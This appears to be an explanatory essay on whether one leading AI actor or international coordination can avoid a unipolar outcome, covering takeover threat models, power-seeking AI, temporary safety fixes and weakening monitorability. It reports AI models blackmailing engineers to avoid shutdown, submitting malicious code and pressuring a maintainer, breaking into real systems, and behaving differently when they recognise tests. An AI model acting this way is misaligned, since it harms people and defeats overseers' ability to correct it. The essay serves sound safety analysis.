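# Can one leading actor, or international coordination, keep rising AI capability from ending in a unipolar outcome?

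## What a unipolar outcome is and who could bring it about

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become steadily more capable, and many researchers expect it to do better than people at most intellectual work. Whoever controls such systems could become very powerful, and so could the systems themselves if nobody controls them. A *unipolar outcome* is a lasting situation in which one state, company, coalition or AI system can overrule everyone else on the matters that decide the future. In a *multipolar outcome*, several independent powers remain and none can overrule the rest, which is roughly how the world works now.

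The worry about power is closely tied to a worry about safety. Methods that keep today's AI systems from seizing power may fail on stronger ones, and a careless developer may not use them at all. People who think so usually look to one of two lasting remedies. In a *single-actor transition*, one company, state or close alliance reaches far more capable AI first and handles the dangerous period largely on its own. Under coordination, developers and states agree to slow or stop AI development. Either remedy could prevent or produce a unipolar outcome.

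### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and controls major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A unipolar outcome is nearly the same thing, but Bostrom's category is wider. It includes a world where every advanced culture has come to hold the same values, or where one moral code has spread everywhere because its followers favor one another. Such a world has little bearing on who might dominate whom, because no one in it needs to overrule anyone else.

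*Superintelligence* means AI that is far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice.

A *power-seeking AI* gains or keeps power in ways its designers and users did not intend. The usual reason to expect such behavior is that power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans ahead and understands its situation has some incentive to acquire it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out this argument at length in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021). *Loss of control* occurs when power-seeking systems, one or many, become the dominant actors and humans cannot reverse it. As used here, the term excludes a dictator who rules through obedient AI, however bad the result, and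 a society that deliberately hands decisions to machines.

An actor that had superintelligence to itself might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines this, with an AI in mind, as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Carlsmith's later series of essays on the alignment problem). This is a high bar, but an actor can meet it without ever dominating the world. A state could hold such an advantage for a year and leave it unused until its rivals caught up. A unipolar outcome could also come about without any actor having such an advantage, if enough governments handed their authority over AI to a common body.

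The advantage could also rest on something other than weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether a country racing to superintelligence could gain control through propaganda and superhuman persuasion, or turn a large economic lead into lasting control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the narrower idea of a decisive *military* advantage, which would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

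### Four kinds of unipolar outcome

The ruler could be an AI that nobody meant to put in charge. Such a system is *misaligned*, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. International relations scholars call the present system of states an anarchy, since no authority stands above them. A state with a decisive advantage could turn that anarchy into a hierarchy, Rendall and colleagues write, but a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch". The state or company that built it would then have no more say than anyone else. This is also the hardest outcome to undo. As Carlsmith points out, more capable systems are better at predicting which bids for power humans will detect and correct, so by the time a system makes its bid in the open, correction may no longer be possible. (An AI ruler need not be misaligned. Bostrom also imagines a friendly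 machine that enforces a few background conditions and that people hardly notice.)

One state or company could instead rule using AI that follows its orders. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, expects whoever leads on superintelligence to have a decisive military advantage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), call the extreme case a "strategic monopoly" and compare its holder to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. People would still hold power, but it matters a great deal whether they are an elected government that courts can restrain or a president or chief executive with a handful of loyal staff. A company would also have to overcome its own government or merge with it.

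Citizens of the winning country might be able to reverse that outcome if their institutions survived, but everyone else would have very little power to do so. Bostrom lists what normally limits the damage when a single state goes wrong: competitors overtake it, neighbors intervene, some of its people leave, and ideas arrive from places that are doing better. All of these depend on there being places outside the state's control. With good enough surveillance, a bad world regime might last forever, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang likewise warn of an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

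A coalition would spread the power among its members. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calling for a group of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". The coalition would then use rewards and pressure to bring other countries into a global regime for AI. Reversal looks somewhat easier in this case, because members can object, withhold support or leave. But they have this leverage only while each controls something the others need, such as chips, data centers or armed forces. If all the important systems run in one member's data centers, that member effectively holds the power alone. Countries outside the coalition are in much the same position as under a single ruler.

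The mildest version of a unipolar outcome is a shared institution that does only a few things, such as preventing anyone from building dangerous AI, and otherwise leaves countries alone. If the decision whether to build superintelligence determines the future, this institution meets the same definition as a world dictatorship, because it can overrule every government on that decision. Whoever appoints its leaders and commands its enforcers holds the power. Its founders could make the arrangement formally reversible by including votes, expiry dates and rights of withdrawal. But the easier it is for a member to leave, the less the institution can do to stop that member from building dangerous AI.

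Bostrom sees a real case for creating such an authority early, because it could prevent arms races and might share the benefits more fairly than a world order formed later by the winner. The objection is that smaller units can fail one at a time, whereas "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." No international body now has the role that a national government has within its own country. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith doubts whether creating one, with a state-like monopoly on violence, would be desirable even if it greatly lowered the risk from misaligned AI.

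### The actors in late 2026

Three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models as of December 2026, and Chinese developers are some months behind. The two countries' governments have rather different attitudes. President Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and the Center for a New American Security (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks the prospects for diplomacy have improved since then. It is unclear who would be in charge on the American side. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though the military was using Anthropic's Claude model in its operations in Iran. According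 to *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, that episode left open whether the firms or the state should govern AI. China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which speeds the flow of technologies like AI to its armed forces.

### How a leader could avoid a unipolar outcome, and a treaty could create one

If one actor pulls far ahead and takes charge of the dangerous period, that seems to create the unipolar outcome it was meant to prevent. The most direct use of such a lead would be to stop every other AI program by threat or military force, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says an actor with a decisive strategic advantage could do. That might well prevent a loss of control, but it would also be a unipolar outcome by any reasonable definition.

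The contradiction disappears if the lead never becomes dominance. Suppose a company is a year ahead and slows down to spend that year on safety research, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It publishes what it learns, and rivals who reach the same level a year later use the methods on their own systems. The company needs time to do this, but it never needs the power to overrule anyone. However, it has only a year for the research, and a rival who does not care about the methods can ignore them.

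Alternatively, the leader could become dominant and then give up its dominance. Aschenbrenner's plan comes close to this. Once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for a nonproliferation regime and common safety norms. Adversaries might well prefer this to the alternatives, but it would not make the world multipolar again, because the United States could still break its promise and overrule them whenever it liked. To give up its dominance, the winner would have to hand its rivals something capable of stopping it, such as AI of comparable strength or a veto over the use of its own systems, and it would probably be reluctant to do so.

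International coordination is often multipolar, but an agreement that matters this much needs some means of enforcement, which may itself create a unipolar power. Carlsmith describes a range of possible regimes, from restraint that one powerful country imposes on everyone to restraint that every country accepts voluntarily, and worries that many versions would concentrate power and centralize AI development. As a rough test, a treaty body that could stop the United States or China if either decided to build restricted AI anyway would be a unipolar power, though perhaps a narrow and useful one. If it could not stop them, the great powers would remain independent and the agreement would last only as long as they wanted it to.

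Some proposals are meant to keep the outcome multipolar. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, which ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In their follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The plan's explicit aims include spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

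### Many powers, and no humans among them

Avoiding a unipolar outcome would not by itself keep people in charge. Carlsmith argues that the danger is nearly all humans permanently losing power, whether to one AI or to many, which is broader than the takeover by a single system that discussions of AI risk often assume. Misaligned systems of similar strength could compete, trade and form alliances with each other without people having any part in it. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who don't benefit from the fact that no single human or institution rules the world.

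On this view, the human position is precarious if nearly all of the most capable systems seek power in unintended ways and those systems drive most scientific and economic growth, however many systems there are. Conversely, an outcome could be unipolar with humans in control, as in a democratic world republic.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the number matters more than this suggests. They use the terms differently, calling an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do, and they tentatively conclude that several would be safer. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. With one superintelligence, there is a 90% chance that no system shares them. With a large population, about a tenth of the systems would, and people might keep some influence as junior partners in a coalition, as small states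 do in world politics. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could die as bystanders in long wars between AI systems, a danger specific to the multipolar case.

If each of twenty systems has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 88%, or 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>. But developers borrow each other's methods, so the chances are probably not fully independent. If all the developers used the same technique, and it had a 10% chance of working for everybody and a 90% chance of working for nobody, twenty systems would be exactly as risky as one. The real situation is presumably between these two cases, so having several systems probably helps a bit, though much less than the thought experiment implies. Even if the chances were independent, a few friendly systems among many hostile ones might not be able to protect anyone.

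Relying on several powerful AI systems to check one another also carries a risk. In the later essays, Carlsmith treats a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage as the extreme case of a wider condition, in which humanity keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to take it or because active efforts to restrict them succeed. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid the extreme case, but mainly because other powerful AI systems would hold the strongest one in check. People would then depend on those other systems. If they teamed up against humans, or if each of them separately stopped taking instructions, humans would lose control of the world even if it stayed multipolar.

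## Why a safety fix can be temporary when capabilities keep rising

Developers try to keep today's AI systems from acting against their wishes by training them on examples of good behavior, testing them before release and monitoring them afterwards, often with a second AI system that reviews the first one's actions. If all of this works on the current generation, the same developers will still build a stronger one, and other companies will reach the current level using their own methods. A *temporary fix* is a measure that prevents loss of control at one level of capability, or for one developer, without securing the next level or the other developers. A *durable transition* is a path after which the risk stays low, either because further scaling (building more capable systems) is safe for everyone who does it or because scaling has stopped.

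If safety fixes lasted by default, each company could keep its own systems safe, and nobody would need a single-actor transition or an international agreement to prevent a loss of control. The need for either therefore depends largely on how quickly fixes stop working as capabilities rise.

### Avoiding, handling and solving the problem

The *alignment problem* is roughly the problem of building AI systems that act as people intend. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith uses "solve" to mean something more modest than finding a permanent answer. He starts from the goals of avoiding a loss of control and getting the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases. But pursuing those benefits can lead to a loss of control.

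People *avoid* the problem if nobody builds superintelligent agents, which is the situation today. They *handle* it if somebody builds such agents and keeps control, but can't safely get them to do most of the useful things they can do. For instance, the builders might trust them only with mathematics, or only inside a very restrictive environment. They *solve* it if somebody builds the agents, keeps control and can safely use their main abilities. Carlsmith uses the term "costly non-failure" for outcomes where people stay safe but give up many of the benefits, and he would accept such an outcome if necessary.

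Avoiding the problem works only while everyone who could build superintelligence refrains from doing so, so a negotiated halt lasts only as long as the agreement behind it. If a company instead handles the problem by limiting its superintelligence to mathematics, it has an obvious incentive to try the system on something more lucrative. It also can't use the system for the work it most needs help with, such as making the next system safe.

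### What a solution can leave out

Solving the problem in this sense requires only that one actor succeed with one fairly minimal superintelligence. Carlsmith compares this standard with several stricter ones.

*Safety at all scales* also covers later generations of AI. It requires people to be able to continue safely from the first superintelligence to the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build. They could change techniques along the way, though some people who speak of "scalable" solutions want a single technique to work throughout.

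A developer achieves *fully competitive safety* if it can keep scaling safely and still keep up with extremely incautious competitors. Safe methods usually require extra time or computing power, or reduce performance, and researchers call this burden the *alignment tax*. Since extremely incautious competitors have no such burden, the careful developer's alignment tax has to be close to zero.

*Adequately competitive safety* is the more realistic standard. It requires only that the tax be low enough to avoid a loss of control, given the rivals who actually exist. A company two years ahead of fairly careful rivals can accept a much higher tax than a company one month ahead of reckless ones. So a method could meet this standard one year and fail it the next just because a rival caught up.

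The remaining standards concern time. *Near-term safety* means no loss of control for, say, the first few decades after the first superintelligences. *Permanent safety* means the world is secure against loss of control forever, either because people know how to scale safely under actual competition or because nobody is scaling. A durable transition falls between the two, since it has to last but can leave some small risk.

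Solving the alignment problem wouldn't guarantee even near-term safety, and Carlsmith gives several reasons. A rogue system might already be loose when the first developer succeeds. The developer's solution might be too slow or expensive for a race that is still going on. Or the developer might have too small a share of the world's power. Suppose a careful company has 5% of the world's AI computing power and a superintelligence that does just what the company asks, while the other 95% runs systems whose makers skipped the precautions. The company's AI doesn't make those other systems safe. The company can offer its methods to the other developers, warn them and defend its own networks. To do more, it would have to persuade them to change course or overpower them.

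People in the field call this further step "stabilizing the situation" or "ending the acute risk period". Carlsmith leaves it out of his definition, partly because some ways of doing it, such as extensive top-down control, are "quite scary in their own right".

### Stronger systems can defeat the fix

If developers penalize a model whenever they catch it lying, it may learn not to lie, or it may learn only to avoid lies they would catch. Either way, it looks honest in testing. Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking compares some fixes to "band-aids" because they correct visible behavior but leave the system's goals unchanged. The difference appears only when the model becomes able to tell lies that its overseers can't detect. By then, the developers have a long record of apparent success, which gives them misplaced confidence in the fix.

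Much simpler systems have already done something similar. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast some simulated organisms replicated. Ofria's program paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop replicating there. Ofria then randomized the inputs to make the test harder to recognize. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test and replicated quickly afterwards. Selection for passing the test was enough to produce this behavior, without the organisms planning it or understanding what a test was.

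Engineers normally cope with failures like this by trial and error. If a bridge collapses, the damage is limited, and the next bridge is better. A power-seeking AI is more like an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory, since it may copy itself and become harder to stop as it spreads. Developers of such systems have little room for error, and waiting for a fix to fail before replacing it may cause serious harm.

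People may get some notice before a catastrophe, because weak systems are more likely to misbehave in ways that people spot and can correct. Carlsmith calls such episodes *warning shots*. He quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who expects that if progress is gradual, people will notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic and presumably won't keep building systems that fail this way.

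Carlsmith thinks it would be overoptimistic to rely on warning shots. Noticing a problem is easier than solving it, and the solution people find may be superficial and temporary. Warning shots should also become rarer as systems get better at predicting what their overseers will detect, even if nobody has fixed the underlying problem. A fall in incidents could then mean that systems are safer or that they are better at avoiding detection, and people would probably prefer the first explanation. In the worst case there would be hardly any warning shots, because systems would learn enough to want power at about the same time as they learned enough to hide that they want it.

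Finally, some developers could see the warnings and carry on, as has happened with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem. Carlsmith admits that the comparison is imperfect, since harm from AI might come more quickly and be easier to trace to whoever caused it.

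### More developers and more competition

Once some developers can build dangerous systems, more will be able to later unless someone prevents it. These developers will differ in how much risk they see and accept. Carlsmith suggests an analogy with the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize. Suppose ten companies each estimate how dangerous a new kind of system is, and their estimates are right on average. The company with the lowest estimate will probably release its system first. Adding more companies tends to push the lowest estimate down, even if no company becomes less responsible.

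Competition then puts careful developers at a disadvantage. Time spent on safety can't be spent on capabilities, so developers who skimp on safety may advance faster. Their rivals can either skimp too, which increases the pressure on everyone, or keep their standards and leave the most powerful systems to the least cautious developers. A developer might even release a system that fails its own safety standards because it expects a competitor to release something worse.

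The strength of these pressures is an empirical question. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but regulation, liability and customers' expectations have kept their safety standards fairly high. Careful AI developers may also have more money and better staff, which would help them stay ahead, and misaligned systems are often bad products. The difficult case is a misaligned system that is useful and behaves well in every test, because even people who suspect a problem will find it hard not to use it.

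### How small risks add up

A made-up example shows why the number of developers and generations matters. Suppose five developers each build ten generations of AI, and each new system has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The probability that none of the fifty systems causes one is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%, so the probability of at least one disaster is about 39%.

| Developers | Generations | Risk per developer in each generation | Chance of at least one disaster |
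|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1% | 39% |
| 5 | 20 | 1% | 63% |
| 5 | 3 | 1% | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 1%, then half as much each time | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 1%, then one percentage point more each time | 94% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.1% for four developers, 5% for the other | 42% |

If each generation carries the same risk, disaster becomes nearly certain if development goes on long enough. If the risk halves with each generation, the total stays below 10% no matter how many generations follow. A durable transition needs the risk to fall in roughly this way, or the scaling to end.

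The remedies change different parts of the calculation. A single-actor transition reduces the number of developers, and in this example going from five to one cuts the risk from 39% to 10%. But if that developer becomes the only one by permanently keeping everyone else out, the outcome is unipolar. A halt reduces the number of generations. A slowdown that spreads the same ten generations over twenty years instead of ten reduces the total risk only if people use the extra time to make each generation safer.

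The last row also covers the case of the careful company with too little power. One careless developer creates almost all the danger, so making the other four perfectly safe would lower the total only from 42% to 40%.

These figures assume that the risks are independent, so that one system's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. As with the twenty superintelligences in the earlier example, shared methods weaken that assumption, but here they lower the total risk, because a single failure is enough for a disaster. If all five developers always failed or succeeded together in any given generation, they would count as one developer, and the 39% would fall to 10%. If the 1% were the probability of a single fact about the world, such as a shared method not working at all, the total for all fifty systems would be 1%. The total also depends on whether people learn from near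 misses.

The formula leaves out Carlsmith's point that many misaligned systems, each doing limited harm, could together cause a catastrophe without coordinating. The 1% is only an illustration. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

### Recent evidence

At least one safety method has already become inadequate, though in a small way. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, it used mostly ordinary chat conversations for safety training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that this had been sufficient for models that people mainly chatted with, but not for models that used software tools and acted on their own. In fictional dilemmas, models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

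Kutasov and colleagues then tried several repairs, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. For the obvious one, they trained the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and showed the AI behaving well. This reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasoning, the figure fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. It mostly made the problem harder to see, which is almost exactly what Carlsmith means by a band-aid.

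The researchers got better results with a less direct approach, training the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This matched the best result from the test-like examples with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. Some kinds of alignment training evidently carry over to unfamiliar situations. But these experiments only tested new situations on models of roughly the same ability, so they don't show whether the training would hold in a model far more capable than its trainers.

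Monitoring is the usual second line of defense, and it seems to be getting weaker. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless somebody intervened. It came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute has tracked those foundations since, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. One reason is that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read. If a future model did seek power, developers would be less likely to catch it with the methods they rely on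 now, though these findings don't show that models seek power.

There have also been warning shots. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions several recent incidents, including one in the institute's own testing. In that July 2026 cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic disclosed four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, after a configuration mistake gave the models internet access. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that they weren't. Anthropic judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and found no attempt at concealment, so these cases were far from attempts to seize power.

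The follow-up to the AISI incident may be more informative than the incident. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, and their outputs more often mentioned being tested. Anthropic's training may have improved the models, or they may have become better at recognizing tests and would behave differently outside one. Carlsmith predicted this sort of ambiguity in 2021, and counting incidents seems unlikely to resolve it.

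### Using each generation to secure the next

The case against all this pessimism is that safety methods don't have to last forever. They have to last until better ones replace them, and AI can help to produce the better ones. In a later essay, Carlsmith describes each developer as having a *capability frontier*, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a *safety range*, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Both can move, and a developer with trustworthy AI could put it to work on extending the range before building anything stronger. (Spending a lead on safety research is one way to find the time.)

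Carlsmith calls the results "transition benefits". A safe superintelligence could help design the next generation, deal with dangers from incautious actors and improve coordination between governments. It might also report that it can't find a safe way to scale further, but humans working alone would hardly have done better. AI well short of superintelligence might be enough to start the process, and methods that fail at very high capability could still help researchers discover methods that work there. In the table's terms, this would turn a constant risk into a falling one.

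Developers have begun to use AI for alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which Claude, without human direction, trained other models to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures. Anthropic acknowledges that the success of alignment research is very hard to measure. That difficulty applies here because a benchmark score can rise for the same reason that Kutasov and colleagues' first repair seemed to work.

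Safeguards against misuse have also become stronger as models have improved. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours in one model generation, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way around the rules of every system they tested. Those safeguards are meant to stop malicious users, who are no cleverer than before, so we can't learn much from them about restraining an AI that is cleverer than its makers.

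Society also reacts to accidents. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build much less nuclear power, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. A frightening enough AI failure could lead to recalls, new laws or international bans. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. But such corrections take time, and there will be less time for them if AI speeds up its own development.

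Each AI in the chain also has to have the goal of keeping the next generation safe, or at least keep it safe given the options it has. A subtly misaligned AI may pass the fault on to its successor while reporting that the work went well, and the successor will be harder to check. The help also has to come in time, and a company in a close race will be tempted to assign most of its automated researchers to capabilities instead. The main crux is probably whether AI speeds up safety research at least as much as it speeds up everything else. If it does, a series of temporary fixes may add up to a durable transition; otherwise, each new generation will arrive with less protection than the last.

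Carlsmith nonetheless warns against demanding permanent safety now, which he thinks amounts to trying to control the future too tightly. He thinks people today should aim to put their successors (who may be the same people a few years later) in a position to get safe help with the problems of their own time. As a more practical objection, he imagines someone who insists on a plan that works even if a sudden breakthrough lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Such a person may end up focusing on highly coercive and centralized global governance, since little else would stop every owner of an old phone. Demanding more certainty that nobody will ever lose control of AI therefore strengthens the case for an authority that can overrule everyone.

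## The case for one actor going first

If safety methods go out of date as AI improves, developers will need time to replace them. Governments could agree to give everyone more time, but a developer that is well ahead already has *lead time*, the months or years of its lead that it could use to work on safety. A single-actor transition relies on lead time to get through the dangerous period, so it doesn't need rivals' consent.

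### The argument in its supporters' terms

The simplest argument is that a careful front-runner is easier to arrange than a treaty. A treaty needs the United States and China to agree and then to keep agreeing for years, while a lead needs only one company or government to behave well. Even people who prefer a treaty give it poor odds. As Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the writers behind *AI 2040: Plan A* put the chance that their proposed US-China deal happens at 3% to 15%. They also estimate a roughly 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. They think a slowdown by the leading company alone is a bit more likely, at 10% to 20%, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*

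Aschenbrenner expects China to be a formidable competitor once its government mobilizes. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a lead of a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. He argues that a national project would protect American secrets and build a lead large enough to leave some margin for safety. A country two years ahead can stop for six months when something looks wrong and keep its lead, which a country two months ahead can't do.

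Amodei's coalition of democracies has a more ambitious goal. He hopes its members can turn their AI superiority into a durable advantage, which could optimistically lead to an "eternal 1991", in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. In 1991 the Soviet Union dissolved and left the democracies without a serious military rival. A coalition would probably look more legitimate than a project run by one country, and its members could restrain each other. But if the coalition kept its superiority forever and acted as one, this would be a permanent unipolar outcome, and Amodei presents it as something to hope for. (In September 2026 he published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so he may now put more weight on slowing down.)

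Critics concede some of this. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they accept that a centralized US project could apply safeguards everywhere at once and keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. Merging the American developers could also lengthen the country's lead and would leave the government with fewer developers to stop if it later decided to halt development.

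### From a lead to a handoff

The actor first has to gain a lead and keep it, which means limiting rivals' access to advanced chips and protecting its research secrets and *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who steals the weights gets the system without training it. Doing all this would be difficult for the United States at present. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns of foreign espionage and of American dependence on Chinese factories for key data center components, many of which could be compromised for surveillance or sabotage. Moving production to the United States would take years.

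The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. If it believes it has a year but has only three months, a rival will overtake it while it is still paused. Barnett and Scher explain that the lead is hard to measure because developers can deliberately make their models underperform on tests, and outsiders may not know how many chips a country has smuggled in or whether it is running a secret project.

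The next step is to use the lead for safety research. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two of the people behind *AI 2040*, have drafted a rough roadmap for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead, which the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes. They would usually have the company keep increasing capabilities until its AI could take over both AI development and safety research if people could trust it. The company would then stop increasing general capabilities and use most of its remaining lead to make that AI trustworthy. Stopping this late lets very capable systems help with the safety research, but the company has to control them before it knows whether they are trustworthy.

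The timing of a slowdown changes if the company's security is poor and China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods. The company would then lose very little of its lead by slowing down early, because China would slow down too.

If the work succeeds, the company reaches what Greenblatt and Larsen call the *handoff*, when its AI systems take over virtually all the work of building their successors, along with the strategic decisions. The handoff wouldn't count as a loss of control as long as people chose it and the systems did what people wanted. But if the company had misjudged the systems, it would have handed power to a misaligned AI.

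The company can't use up its whole lead before the handoff, since its AI also needs time to proceed safely. Suppose the company starts nine months ahead and pauses for six, leaving a three-month lead. If safe methods then make it 20% slower than its closest rival, the rival gains a fifth of a month every month and catches up in 15 months. If they make it 50% slower, the rival catches up in six months. By then, the company needs some way to prevent the rival from building a dangerous system.

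### Three endings

The leader could block its rivals. Greenblatt and Larsen mention hacking, secret loyalties planted in competitors' systems and world takeover. The leader could also get so far ahead that its rivals' systems no longer mattered. Any of these would probably produce a unipolar outcome if the leader kept its position. Regulation is a gentler way to block competitors, though American regulation doesn't bind China. A government that barred competitors from building AI might still be able to overrule the remaining company.

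The leader could instead share its safety methods. If the alignment tax (the added expense and lost performance from making a system safe) is low enough, rivals will use the methods out of self-interest, and the world will end up with many aligned AI systems under different owners. That result would most clearly avoid a unipolar outcome. The leader could also add defenses, such as better cybersecurity, to protect people from developers who refuse to use the methods. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defense, since some technologies, including biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack.

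Finally, the leader could *pass authority to a wider body*, such as an international agency that controls the most advanced systems. This would remove the original leader from power, but like a strong treaty body, the agency would be a unipolar power unless the major powers could refuse its orders. Passing authority to an agency is therefore not equivalent to sharing.

Nobody knows how high the alignment tax will be. A company that sincerely plans to share its methods may therefore also want to be able to block its rivals, in case the tax is high. To outsiders, such a company would look much like one that had planned to dominate from the start.

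Greenblatt and Larsen also consider a fourth possibility, which they call "self immolation". The leader stops scaling, lets competitors overtake it and devotes everything to safety research that the new leader could use. This removes any risk that the careful company will dominate. They think it is quite unlikely to be politically feasible, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. They also note that the new leader might not implement the research well.

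### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares scenarios with different amounts of political will, including a Plan E not listed in the title. The table combines Greenblatt's descriptions with the risk figures and scenario probabilities given in Charbel Raphael's critical response.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety | Chance of the scenario | Risk of AI takeover in it |
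|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | 15% | 75% |

Plans B and C are single-actor transitions, and Plan A is the coordinated alternative. Plans D and E are roughly what happens if neither approach gets enough support.

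If we weight each scenario's risk by its probability, the overall risk of takeover is about 38%, and Plans D and E account for more than four-fifths of it. Moving from Plan D to Plan C lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, while moving from Plan B to Plan A lowers it by only six. If every Plan D world became a Plan C world, the overall risk would fall to about 27%. This helps explain why Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, even though Plan A is the safest. On these figures, getting one company to take safety seriously for a few months would reduce the risk substantially.

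But the figures are judgements, because nobody has observed a takeover rate for any of these plans, and informed people disagree widely. Hamamoto reports that when the *AI 2040* team considered its own version of Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of takeover at roughly 70%, two of their colleagues at about half and another at about a third. Greenblatt again said about 20%. The plans' definitions have shifted slightly since 2025, but that can't explain a gap between 20% and 70% among people assessing the same plan.

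Eli Lifland, another member of the team, gives estimates that imply a 28% risk for Plan A, 50% for Plan B and 75% for Plan D. He says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the others. He and Greenblatt agree on how the plans rank but disagree about how much a unilateral lead helps. Going from Plan D to Plan B cuts the risk by about 70% on Greenblatt's figures and by a third on Lifland's.

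A plan can also go badly without an AI takeover. Lifland gives Plan B a 50% chance of avoiding takeover but only a 25% chance of leading to a great future. So he expects a disappointing or worse result in half of the cases where Plan B avoids takeover. A war or a dictatorship would count as such a result, and Greenblatt's 13% doesn't include either.

### Is the lead long enough?

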